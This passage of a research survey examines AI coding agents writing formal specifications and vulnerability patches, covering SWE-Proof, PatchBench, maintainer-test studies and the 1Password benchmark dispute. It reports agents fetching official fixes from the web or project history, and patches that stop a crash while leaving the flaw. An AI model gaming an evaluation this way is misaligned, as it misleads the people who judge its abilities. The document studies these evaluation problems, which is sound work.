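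The form of a property may matter as much as its length. Most of the programmers who used Aporia found its list of decisions helpful, but 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests the assistants produced. TiCoder comes closest to a direct comparison, and its participants judged code better after answering questions about tests. But they also read the code and had fewer programs to choose from, so the result supports adding questions to code review but not replacing code review with them.

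## Whether agents can write correct specifications themselves

If an agent could write a correct specification from an issue, developers would have much less to answer and review. Researchers disagree about whether agents can do this. In BRIEF, AutoCodeSherpa and Prometheus, patches improved when a language model first inferred what the developer intended. *SWE-Proof*, which appeared in September 2026, reports no improvement when an agent wrote its own specification, but a large improvement when the agent was given a correct one.

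### A formal version of 500 real issues

*SWE-Proof* covers every issue in SWE-bench Verified. For each one, a group of agents prepared five things:

1. A formal specification of the behaviour after the fix.
2. Axioms, which are assumptions about existing functions that the fix calls but doesn't change.
3. A reference implementation, which is the fix rewritten in a language that a verifier can check. It must satisfy the specification.
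4. A pre-fix implementation that contains the original bug. The verifier must reject it.
5. A Python patch that makes the same change in the real repository.

The agents did this separately for three verification languages. Nagini checks Python code with added contracts, and Velvet is a small programming language built inside Lean. Both pass their queries to an SMT solver. The third is Lean itself, where an agent writes the proof and Lean's kernel checks it.

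One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When a user drew a histogram as an outline, the chart cut off part of it. Matplotlib was working out the chart's limits from a simplified version of the outline with some of the points left out. The specification requires a box around all the original points. If there are any points, the box must meet two conditions:

- Every point (x, y) satisfies xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax.
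- Some point has x = xmin, some point has x = xmax, and likewise for ymin and ymax.

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 3). The correct box spans 0 to 2 horizontally and 0 to 5 vertically. If the simplified outline leaves out (1, 5), the box stops at a height of 3 and breaks the first condition. The second condition is necessary because a box from −100 to 100 in both directions would also contain every point.

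The fix calls an existing function that can either simplify the outline or keep all of it. The agents wrote an axiom that this function returns the original points in order when told to keep everything, but they did not verify the function itself. The reference implementation goes through those points and widens the box whenever a point lies outside it. The Lean proof shows that the resulting box meets both conditions for any list of points, provided the axiom is true.

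### Checks on the specifications

The researchers accepted an issue's files only if they passed a series of checks, which they call gates. The most important are:

- **Discrimination:** the verifier accepts the reference implementation and rejects the pre-fix one.
- **Mutation:** a program changes one operator at a time in the reference implementation, for example turning `<` into `>`. The verifier must reject at least 80% of the altered versions.
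- **Axioms:** a test program runs the real function on many inputs and looks for one that contradicts the axiom.
- **Conformance:** another program compares the reference implementation with the patched repository code on generated inputs. Across the 500 issues, it compared 129.8 million inputs and found no disagreement.
- **Attack:** language models try to write a wrong implementation that the verifier accepts, or to find correct behaviour that the specification forbids.

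The attacks exposed gaps in the specifications. In one Django issue, deleting an object left its old identifier in memory, and the fix was a single line. An early Nagini specification accepted a program that cleared the identifier but got the number of deleted rows in a way that would need an extra database query. The agents rewrote the specification so that no implementation could read that number from the database. Another attack produced a different but correct fix, which cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the deletion failed. The verifier accepted this program, and it also passed the developers' tests.

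The agents that wrote these specifications could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests, which an agent repairing a new bug does not have.

### What a specification added

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 issues under several conditions. Opus could search the repository and run its existing tests, but it never saw the hidden tests that decided whether it had resolved an issue. The ranges below cover the three verification languages:

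| What Opus had to work with | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue | 85.0% |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write a specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The issue and the names of the functions and files to edit | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

Writing its own specification didn't help Opus resolve more issues. Over four repetitions of the Nagini experiment, Opus resolved an average of 84.8% of issues with a self-written specification and 85.05% without one, a difference well within chance. Opus also processed more than twice as much input text when it wrote a specification.

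The order in which Opus works may be part of the reason. In a version of the experiment that graded both the specification and the patch, Opus was instructed to derive its patch from verified code, but with Nagini it edited the repository first in about three-quarters of the runs. A specification written after the patch is likely to repeat any misunderstanding in it. In one run on the Django deletion bug, Opus had already written the right fix when it first called the verifier. The verifier rejected two drafts of the specification, both over Nagini's rules for reading a variable, which were unrelated to the bug.

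A correct specification helped a great deal, but it also showed Opus which functions to change. The location-only condition is meant to separate these two effects. The table gives a score of 88.2% for that condition, so knowing where to edit would account for 3.2 points of the average gain of 10.1, and the specification and verifier for the other 6.9. But the same paper also reports four runs of the location-only condition that averaged 92.3%, with none below 91.4%. On the four-run averages for Nagini, location accounts for about 7.2 points and the specification for only 4.1. The specification's own share of the gain is therefore between about a third and two-thirds.

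That share also varied with the type of fix. When a fix touched more than one file, a correct specification raised the resolution rate by 19.8 points compared with the issue alone, but did not raise it compared with the locations. For issues with three to five failing tests, it raised the rate by 10.7 points compared with the locations, probably because the required behaviour was harder to work out from the issue.

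Some of the benefit came from information that the issue didn't contain. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a function returned a list of probability thresholds that started with a value above 1. The person who reported this suggested capping the values at 1, but the developers set the first value to infinity, and the hidden tests check for infinity. A correct specification has to mention infinity, which reveals the fix. The researchers found that revealing the fix in this way was unavoidable in 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the language. The results with a supplied specification are therefore an upper bound on what an agent could achieve by writing a good one itself.

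### Most failures leave something out

The researchers also tested specification writing by itself. Opus received the issue and the repository, and had to write a specification and a small implementation that satisfied it. Three auditors, also language models, judged each specification on five properties. They could run the verifier and test the axioms against the real code. A specification passed if a majority accepted all five:

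| Property | Meaning | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | The assumptions about existing functions are true. | 1.9% |
| Admissibility | The preconditions allow every input that the fixed code should handle. | 3.1% |
| Soundness | The specification doesn't forbid the intended behaviour. | 13.1% |
| Completeness | No buggy version of the modelled functions satisfies it. | 3.9% |
| Faithfulness | It covers all the behaviour that the issue requires. | 42.5% |

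With Nagini, 46.0% of Opus's specifications passed, compared with 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean. The main problem was faithfulness, because Opus wrote specifications that were true but covered too little. Proof was not the obstacle, since in each of the four Nagini runs Opus's implementation satisfied its own specification for at least 499 of the 500 issues.

A Django bug shows how this happens. A visitor could crash a web form for choosing dates by entering an enormous year, such as 1234567821345678. The form already handled impossible dates by returning the year, month and day joined by dashes. Opus extended that code to cover the new error, so the form returned `1234567821345678-1-1`. The developers' fix returns `0-0-0`, which the form then rejects as an invalid date.

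Opus's specification recorded only whether a date was valid or had to be handled as an error, not the text that the form returned for an error. Both the developers' fix and Opus's patch satisfied it, and the verifier accepted Opus's version on the first attempt, but the patch failed the hidden tests. In a separate run that asked only for a specification, Opus omitted the same text. All three auditors judged the specification unfaithful because of this omission, but accepted its other four properties.

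The part of the issue that the researchers quote describes the crash but not the text to return, so Opus had to work that out. It had a clue, because it printed the returned text when it checked that the crash was gone. Passing that text back to the form would have been a better test. The issue therefore seems to have left something out, but Opus also didn't investigate far enough.

Opus's performance also varied a lot between attempts. Over four Nagini runs, it wrote an acceptable specification every time for 23.6% of the issues, and at least once for 72.2%. Generating several specifications might therefore help, but the agent would still need a way to recognise the faithful one. The auditors could refer to the developers' fix, which an agent working on a new bug doesn't have.

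Agents write better specifications when they are describing existing behaviour, as SpecAgent did in Ma and colleagues' work. But a specification for a bug fix has to describe behaviour that the code doesn't have yet.

Bad specifications and bad patches tended to occur together. The researchers audited the specifications that Opus had written alongside its patches, without showing the auditors the patches or their test results. On average, 92.3% of the specifications failed the audit when the patch hadn't resolved the issue, compared with 50.5% when it had. The bad specifications didn't necessarily cause the bad patches, because the same misreading can produce both, as it did with the date form, and difficult issues may lead to more mistakes in both. About half the specifications written alongside successful patches also failed, so Opus often wrote a working fix without being able to specify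 it fully.

### An audit of patches that passed

The researchers also checked whether the patches Opus wrote from the issue alone were correct. For each patch that passed the hidden tests, a language model tried to write another test that the patch failed and the developers' fix passed. Counting patches that failed such a test as incorrect reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%.

The drop of 26.8 points is a share of all 500 issues, or about 134 patches. That is 31.5% of the 425 patches that passed (26.8 ÷ 85.0), which is more than the roughly one quarter that *SWE-Proof* reports.

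Some of those 134 patches may be reasonable readings of the issue, because the audit uses the developers' fix as the standard, and that fix may reflect a choice the issue didn't call for. According to one appendix, the researchers never ran this audit on the unaided patches, although the main results include it and another appendix lists it as complete. The figure is good evidence that hidden tests miss mistakes, but the exact share is uncertain.

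### Formal specifications compared with structured English

A formal specification is also a careful description of the problem, so it might help even if no machine checked anything against it. To test this, the researchers prepared a fourth version of each specification in structured English, which uses fixed sentence patterns, as in "When a user deletes an object, then the system shall clear its identifier."

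With a correct specification in structured English, Opus resolved 97.8% of the issues, more than with any of the three formal languages. The rate fell to 80.0% when patches also had to pass an audit like the one above. With formal specifications, the average fell only from 95.1% to 94.2% under a stricter check of a different kind. The researchers conclude that formal specifications catch mistakes that structured English misses.

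The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the two groups of patches were checked differently. A language model searched for inputs on which the patches with structured English specifications were wrong. For the patches with formal specifications, a verifier checked Opus's translation of the fix, and three models then judged whether the translation matched the patch. The researchers never searched for counterexamples to the patches that passed these formal checks. They acknowledge in an appendix that the results don't show that structured English is a weaker way to describe behaviour. Running the same search on both groups would be a fairer test.

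### Limits of the results

The proofs are about translations of the fix, not the Python code that users run. For the reference implementations, tests on millions of inputs and audits by language models support the match between the two. For Opus's own submissions, the evidence for the match is the judgement of three models, which accepted it in more than 99% of the cases they reviewed. That rate could mean the translations were very accurate or the judges were lenient.

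Language models also judged whether Opus's specifications were faithful. They usually agreed, and in one set of Nagini runs all three gave the same overall verdict on 82% of specifications. But models can agree because they make the same mistake, and the researchers describe the verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

All the results come from one model in a simple agent that issued one command at a time. The issues and their fixes are also public, so some may have been in Opus's training data. A specification would have helped little with any fix the model had memorized.

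Results on a harder benchmark were less favourable. The researchers built specifications for SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change or add nine functions on average, compared with two in SWE-bench Verified. They tested Opus on 242 Python issues:

| What Opus had to work with | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue | 61.2% |
| The issue, with instructions to write a formal specification | 49.2% to 50.8% |
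| The issue and the locations to edit | 61.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 55.8% to 59.9% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 73.1% |

Here, writing a specification made Opus worse, and even a correct formal specification didn't help. The researchers suggest that the formal specification led Opus to focus on only part of the change. The Nagini specifications described 1.2 functions on average, so they left out most of each fix. The structured English is broader because an author can add a requirement without modeling it in logic, which probably explains why it still helped. For 22 of the 266 Python issues in the benchmark, the agents could not build a specification in any of the three formal languages, mostly because the fix only renamed or moved code and didn't change any computed value.

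### Why other systems reported gains

Several differences between the experiments could explain why BRIEF, Prometheus and AutoCodeSherpa improved patches while Opus gained nothing from its own specifications.

The agents that Su and colleagues tested started out weaker than Opus. Without BRIEF, they fixed between 7% and 24% of the bugs, while Opus started at 85.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A plan may help a weak agent most by saving it from unproductive attempts. RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna averaged 39.7 rounds of repair per bug without BRIEF and 34.7 with it. Opus rarely ran out of steps, reaching its limit of 250 in only 25 of 53,500 runs. ReinFix, the stronger of the two repair agents, also gained less from BRIEF. With GPT-6-Luna, it fixed 124 more bugs, while RepairAgent fixed 197 more.

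Lack of room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, however. Opus failed to resolve nearly 40% of the SWE-bench Pro issues, and writing a specification made its results worse.

BRIEF gave RepairAgent documentation, code and failing tests. This evidence alone accounted for about a third of the gain, and the full system lost most of its benefit when any one of the three was missing. Opus had less evidence to base a specification on because it had no failing tests from the developers.

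BRIEF was also given the location of the buggy method. In the closest condition in *SWE-Proof*, Opus received the locations and had to write both a specification and a patch. It resolved 89.8% to 92.4% of the issues, which is on average about three points higher than the 88.2% reported for locations alone, but no higher than the four-run average of 92.3%.

Opus did no better when it wrote its own specifications in structured English instead of formal logic, resolving 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 50.8% of SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that the problem isn't agents writing good plans in English and then losing important details when they translate them into contracts. The notation did matter on SWE-bench Pro when the specification was already correct, because structured English covered more of the required behaviour. But BRIEF's agents had to infer that behaviour, and changing the notation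 doesn't make that easier.

Wang and Huang checked Prometheus's scenarios against the developer's fix, and they argue that such checks, together with a strict scenario format, can control a model's hallucinations. Opus also had to follow a strict format when it wrote specifications, but it had no correct answers to check them against, and it gained nothing. Prometheus is therefore closer to the experiments in which Opus received a correct specification, and its results agree with theirs. Checks against the developer's fix don't explain the gains from BRIEF and AutoCodeSherpa, which didn't use that fix.

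Kang and colleagues designed AutoCodeSherpa to describe the bug instead of the fix, so it can check much of its work by running the buggy program. An agent can't check a description of the new behaviour this way, because no program behaves like that yet. AutoCodeSherpa also judged patches that another agent had written, so the two agents were less likely to share a misreading than when Opus wrote both the specification and the patch in one run.

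The evidence best supports a different explanation for each of the three systems. The known fix is enough to explain much of Prometheus's gain. BRIEF probably helped because its agents were weak and used their failing tests poorly. AutoCodeSherpa had the easier task of describing the bug, and the agent that used its explanations was simple. None of the experiments varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

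### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would use one strong agent on recent issues whose fixes appeared after the model's training. In the conditions with a specification, a separate run of the same model would write it before the agent edited any code. Every condition would have the same total budget, so that a specification had to do more good than spending the same money on further attempts. The following comparisons would separate the explanations:

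| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The issue alone, or with documentation and related code | The agent wasn't finding or using the evidence. |
| The raw evidence, or a prose specification based on it | Interpreting the evidence first helps. |
| A prose specification, or a formal one with the same content | The notation or the verifier matters. |
| A specification chosen without the developers' fix, or with it | The gain depends on already knowing the answer. |

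The researchers would run each comparison with and without a failing test from the developers, and repeat it with a weaker agent. They would then search for counterexamples to every patch in the same way. Reviewers who didn't know how the agent had produced a patch would decide whether each counterexample showed a real mistake or only a choice that differed from the developers'.

In one pair of *SWE-Proof* runs, one with Opus's own specification and one without, Opus succeeded in only one of the two on 38 of the 500 issues. If results differed that often, the experiment would need about 700 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain in any one comparison.

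The most important practical comparison is between patches written from an issue alone and patches written with a specification inferred from that issue, without a failing test or known fix. Developers could reasonably let agents infer more of their intent if the specification helped a strong agent write better patches. If it helped only when developers supplied a failing test, someone would still have to say what the code should do.

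## Whether a patch that passes its checks has removed the vulnerability

Many benchmarks count a vulnerability as fixed if the PoC no longer crashes the patched program and the program still passes its tests. Researchers who examine these patches more closely keep finding that many are wrong. They disagree about how many, and about how much of the failure is due to the agents rather than the way people test them.

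### A crash far from its cause

A patch can stop a crash and leave the bug in place, as with CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in the Ruby interpreter mruby that Shen and colleagues describe in detail.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler turns the source code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. The two must agree on how to pass arguments to a method. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler gives each argument its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single slot.

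The bug affects assignments to part of a string, which mruby treats as method calls. The value being assigned counts as an argument, and so does a keyword argument, so a call with 13 ordinary arguments can have 15 in total:

13 ordinary + 1 keyword + 1 assigned value = 15

The compiler should therefore have started packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one line compared the number with 14, so the compiler left all 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, so it treated the first one as the address of an array and read memory that it shouldn't have.

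The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, to confirm that the first argument really was an array. The PoC no longer crashed the program, but two problems remained:

- The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent guarded only one. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read.
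- If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the check. Suppose it is [7, 8]. The virtual machine then takes 7 and 8 to be the whole list of arguments, ignores the other 14, and produces a wrong result without crashing.

The crash report was of little help here because it lists only the crash stack, the functions that were running when the program crashed. The compiler had already finished, so none of its functions appeared.

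Agents tend to edit the functions listed in the crash report. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 tasks from SEC-Bench, and 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside those functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and stopped the PoC. Some of these patches may be correct, since a flaw can have more than one correct fix, but testing with a single PoC isn't enough to distinguish them from patches like the one for mruby.

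### Testing a patch on related inputs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, released in September 2026, to distinguish patches that remove a vulnerability from those that only pass their checks. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and it evaluates each patch by comparing it with a reference fix that the researchers prepared by hand. They started from the developers' fixes but discarded those that missed the root cause.

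The security check fuzzes the vulnerable program for 20 minutes. Half of that time goes to a fuzzer that follows the proof-of-concept input's path through the program and then branches off. This fuzzer typically finds 33 more inputs that trigger the vulnerability. A patch must stop every collected crash to pass.

The semantic check uses inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the one with the reference fix. On these inputs, the agent's version must run without sanitizer errors and give the same output as the reference version. It must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both checks.

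Here are the results for six of the 11 agents. Atlantis is the system that Team Atlanta built for the AI Cyber Challenge, and it had a larger budget than the others:

| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Passes the security check | Passes the semantic check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
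| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Averaged over all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the PoC but only 45.3% of tasks were solved, so a benchmark that checked only the PoC would have overstated success by a factor of 1.83. It would also have ranked the agents wrongly. GPT-5 would have looked almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol and much better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved fewer tasks than either. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

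Few patches introduced new sanitizer errors. Semantic failures usually involved a changed result, such as a wrongly decoded value or a different output file. Comparing outputs caught mistakes that every other check missed, and without it the solved rate would have been 8.1 points higher on average. The researchers read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and judged all of them wrong.

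These rates don't describe vulnerabilities in general, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose fix lies off the crash stack. Guarding the crash site is least likely to work for these flaws. They made up 92 of the 300 SEC-Bench tasks, so they are common but not typical. The researchers also rewrote the code around each flaw, partly by inserting confusing elements, which may have made some tasks harder than real ones.

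The checks are too lenient. The researchers reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left part of the root cause in place. The semantic check also needs a correct fix to compare against, so nobody can use it in this form on a new vulnerability.

### Judging patches by the maintainers' tests

Developers who fix a bug often add a test that describes how the fixed code should behave. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used such tests to judge patches for 112 past bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They required projects to build quickly and have good tests, but did not select bugs by the location of the fix.

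One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which returns a list running from one value to another. The function added numeric codes for the types of its two arguments to decide whether both were text. Some mixed pairs passed this check, and `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a value as text when it wasn't.

The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Another possible patch raises an error just before the crash unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the second patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which should work by converting the text '0' to a number. Only the test the developers added with their fix exposes this difference.

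Le and colleagues ran three of Anthropic's models in the same open-source agent, OpenCode. The agent saw a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC:

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
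| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about one in three patches that stopped the crash did something the maintainers didn't want. The gap between stopping crashes and passing the maintainers' tests is large, but it is narrowing with newer models. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the rate of passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points, while the rate of stopping crashes rose by 12.5. These figures, from Le and colleagues, don't support their claim that success on the maintainers' tests has improved much more slowly than success at stopping crashes.

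A patch that fails a maintainer's test may still have removed the vulnerability. The stricter PHP patch, for example, stops the crash but breaks a feature. Some tests also accept only one of several reasonable choices, as scikit-learn's did when it required a threshold of infinity. The 60.7% therefore measures agreement with the maintainers. The share of patches that made the program safe could be higher, or it could be lower, because the maintainers' tests cover only a few inputs.

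Another of their experiments shows that a score can rise without much improvement in the patches. For each of the 62 bugs in Go, the PoC is a short, readable program. Letting the agent see it raised the share of crashes that Sonnet 4.0 stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but raised its success on the maintainers' tests only from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, where most PoCs are unreadable binary files, showing them to the agent changed neither figure.

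### Scores distorted by known answers and faulty scoring

Shen and colleagues scored how closely each patch resembled the developers' fix to find out how often agents reproduce fixes from their training data. The score compares the changed lines and the structure of the nearby code, and ignores comments and the wording of messages. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1.

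On SEC-Bench, an average of 25% of the agents' patches passed that threshold. When the same models had no tools and saw only the vulnerable code, 11% of their patches did. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context an agent gathers helps the model recall the fix. To prevent such recall in PatchBench, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the code around it. Almost no patches passed the threshold after that.

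However, similarity is weak evidence that an agent remembered the fix. A missing bounds check may have only one natural fix, and an agent that can run the program is more likely to find it. The agents may also have been able to look up the fix. In a survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, Le and colleagues found that SEC-Bench leaves the project's full history in the agent's workspace, where the agent can find the developers' fix with one command. This weakness also affects other SEC-Bench results, including ContraFix's, although there is no sign that ContraFix looked up fixes this way.

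Le and colleagues saw agents find answers in several ways when they ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5:

- For a flaw in the Go package xz, the agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests, and the last of them fetched the official fix.
- For a flaw in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the description mentioned an earlier bug. The agent searched the project's history for it, found a commit containing the change it needed, and followed that commit almost line for line.
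- For a crash in PHP, the researchers had put the build instructions in the same folder as the official patch. The agent read both.

The agent in the bluemonday case did nothing wrong by checking the project's history, since a human programmer would also do so. But its success is not evidence that it could have fixed a new flaw.

Mistakes in evaluation can also make agents look worse. In Fiber, a web framework, the agent fixed the cause and extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had edited the same test, so their edit could not be applied to the agent's version of the file, and the scoring program recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. Separately, Claude Code silently sent each command to a second model for a safety check. The researchers' setup had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes, and a slow project could run out of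 time.

In a full run, each of these problems affected between about 5% of cases (access to the wrong folder) and about 32% (clashing test files). The researchers' standard setup deletes the project's history and restores the test files before scoring, so these problems don't explain the 90.2% and 60.7% above. But they make it unwise to compare two agents whose published scores differ by a few points.

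### Wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge avoided much of the problem of known answers because security experts wrote its vulnerabilities for the competition. They chose them for variety rather than for difficulty, as in PatchBench. Shen and colleagues report that *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the competition, still found that 16% to 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. The range covers Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code with models from 2025.

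In the February 2026 trial by Team Atlanta, the share still ranged from about 20% for the best combinations of agent and model to about 40% for the worst. The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by what was wrong with them. Some had more than one problem:

| Problem | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke the program's normal behaviour | 55 | Adds a correct check for a null pointer, but also returns early and skips later work |
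| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarges a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that overran it |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | Limits the size of a memory allocation, but sets the limit far too high |
| Relied on the wrong function or type | 15 | Uses a packet's stated length, which the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong defence | 15 | Restricts a dangerous feature that it should have switched off |
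| Divided the reviewers | 4 | Is reasonable but imperfect |

The reviewers agreed on nearly all of these patches, so few of the failures are matters of personal judgment, though they were all members of the team.

### The dispute over 1Password's study

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work at the password manager company 1Password, report the lowest success rate. They picked six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the fixes to be in the models' training data. Each official fix had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. One of the vulnerabilities was Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine.

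For each vulnerability, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches: 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three working arrangements. In one arrangement the model had a single attempt, in another it could revise with the help of a validator, and in the third it could explore freely. That made 6,480 patches. The researchers removed 400 because the model seemed to have gone looking for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

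| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile. For example, Spring AI, a Java library, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input first. The better fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so it doesn't matter which characters get through.

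Some prompts contained deliberately wrong information about the cause or the fix. The share of clean fixes was 15% when the prompt contained wrong information and 31% when all the information was correct.

The security company Trail of Bits replied on 15 September 2026 in a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the company's objections that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning setting instead of the highest. Trail of Bits also excluded the patches that appeared to use the official fix, and found that 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

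Trail of Bits and 1Password both have a stake in the question. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software using OpenAI's models (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). Mierczuk and colleagues criticise two patches from that programme in their study. 1Password, which sells security products, launched a new research group with the study. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026), Hussain says the study's authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain complains that they ignored most of the earlier research on the subject.

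The 86% and the 26.0% are compatible because a patch can count towards the first but not the second. For example, a Spring AI patch that neutralises the characters in the supplied exploit counts towards the 86%, but not towards the 26.0% if it also rejects harmless input or misses another route to the unsafe component. PatchBench has a similar gap, with 97.7% of Claude Code's patches stopping the PoC and 56.8% passing all the checks. Wheeler reports that Trail of Bits itself calls 86% far too generous as an estimate of complete repairs. The two figures also cover different sets of patches, since 3,067 is about half of 6,080.

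The objections about the setup have some merit. Misleading prompts can't explain most of the failures, because the success rate was only 31% without them. A ban on testing could matter more, since coding agents normally rely on running the code. 1Password says it wanted to model constraints developers plausibly face, such as cost limits and bad information, and accepts that they may have hurt the models' performance. 1Password asked Anthropic for its view, and Anthropic recommended checking patches by running the code instead of inspecting it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

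The grading may be a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 and Opus graded every patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, uses the paper's own figures to show that these grades were unreliable. They matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The official fix for Copy Fail, which served as the answer key, contained an error that the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. By Ottenheimer's count, 248 of the models' patches repeated the error and the graders flagged it in 24 of them.

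That mistake makes the models' results look better than they should. The reported share of patches that added a new vulnerability was 4.5%, and counting the other 224 would raise it to roughly 8%. The restrictions that Trail of Bits objects to made the results look worse, so the true rate of clean fixes under normal conditions could be above or below 26.0%. 1Password published an updated paper on 26 October and has released all the patches, so others can grade them again.

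Nobody knows how well people would have done on the same six vulnerabilities. Human fixes also fail, as the kernel maintainers' first attempt at Copy Fail did, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how often. In a fair comparison, engineers would get the same reports, tools and time as the agents, and reviewers would judge all the patches without knowing who wrote them. Without that comparison, the study can show that these patches needed careful review, but not that a person would have written better ones.

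### Which wrong patches a derived property would catch

PatchBench roughly indicates how many wrong patches a property derived from the crash could have stopped. Codex's patches blocked the original proof-of-concept input in 207 of the 213 tasks. In 33 of those, a related input still triggered a sanitizer error. In another 48, the patch blocked every crashing input but changed what the program did on harmless ones. Codex solved the remaining 126.

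A condition such as "every access stays inside its block of memory" rules out all 33 patches, because each still allows an input that violates a condition of this kind. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays. A solver that covered every path would have found these cases. Search also finds many of them, as PatchBench's fuzzing and P2Patch's attacking agent did.

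Whether a proof rules out the vulnerability depends on where the property is required to hold. In mruby, the agent's guard would satisfy a condition like ExtractFix's at the one read that crashed, so a proof would succeed even though the array version of the bug remained. To catch that version, the analysis would have to require the condition wherever the virtual machine reads packed arguments. A better property is that the compiler packs the arguments exactly when the virtual machine reads them as packed. An agent could work out this rule from the code alone, because the compiler and the virtual machine both depend on it. Checking the rule would also catch wrong answers that don't cause a crash. But the agent would first have to look at the compiler, which doesn't appear in the crash report.

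No one has tried this on PatchBench's wrong patches, and the analysis might fail on programs of that size, as LoopRepair's symbolic execution usually did.

The crash condition doesn't expose the faults in the other 48 patches, which satisfy it as far as anyone has tested. Comparing the patched program with the old one reveals some of these failures. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the agent Buttercup prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information from encrypted connections. An attempt to prove that the patch preserves correct old behaviour would fail at once, and a simple comparison of outputs would also reveal the problem.

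The old program is an unreliable standard when it already gave wrong answers without crashing. For example, when the first unpacked argument was an array, the original mruby silently used the wrong arguments, and a tool like RegVer would treat that as behaviour to preserve.

For other patches, the missing information is a decision about what the software should do. One of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge was a variant of a famous vulnerability in Log4j, a Java logging library that could fetch and use objects from an address in a log message. Many agents limited the feature to certain protocols, but the reviewers thought the right fix was to switch it off. It is easy to check that the library never fetches anything. But that requirement doesn't follow from the crash or from the old code, which was written to fetch things, so somebody has to decide that the feature isn't worth the risk.

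## When to accept an agent's fix to security-relevant code

A maintainer who receives an agent's patch has to merge it, send it back or reject it, usually without being certain that it is correct. The decision depends on how likely the patch is to be correct, given the checks it has passed, and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

### Four ways to earn trust

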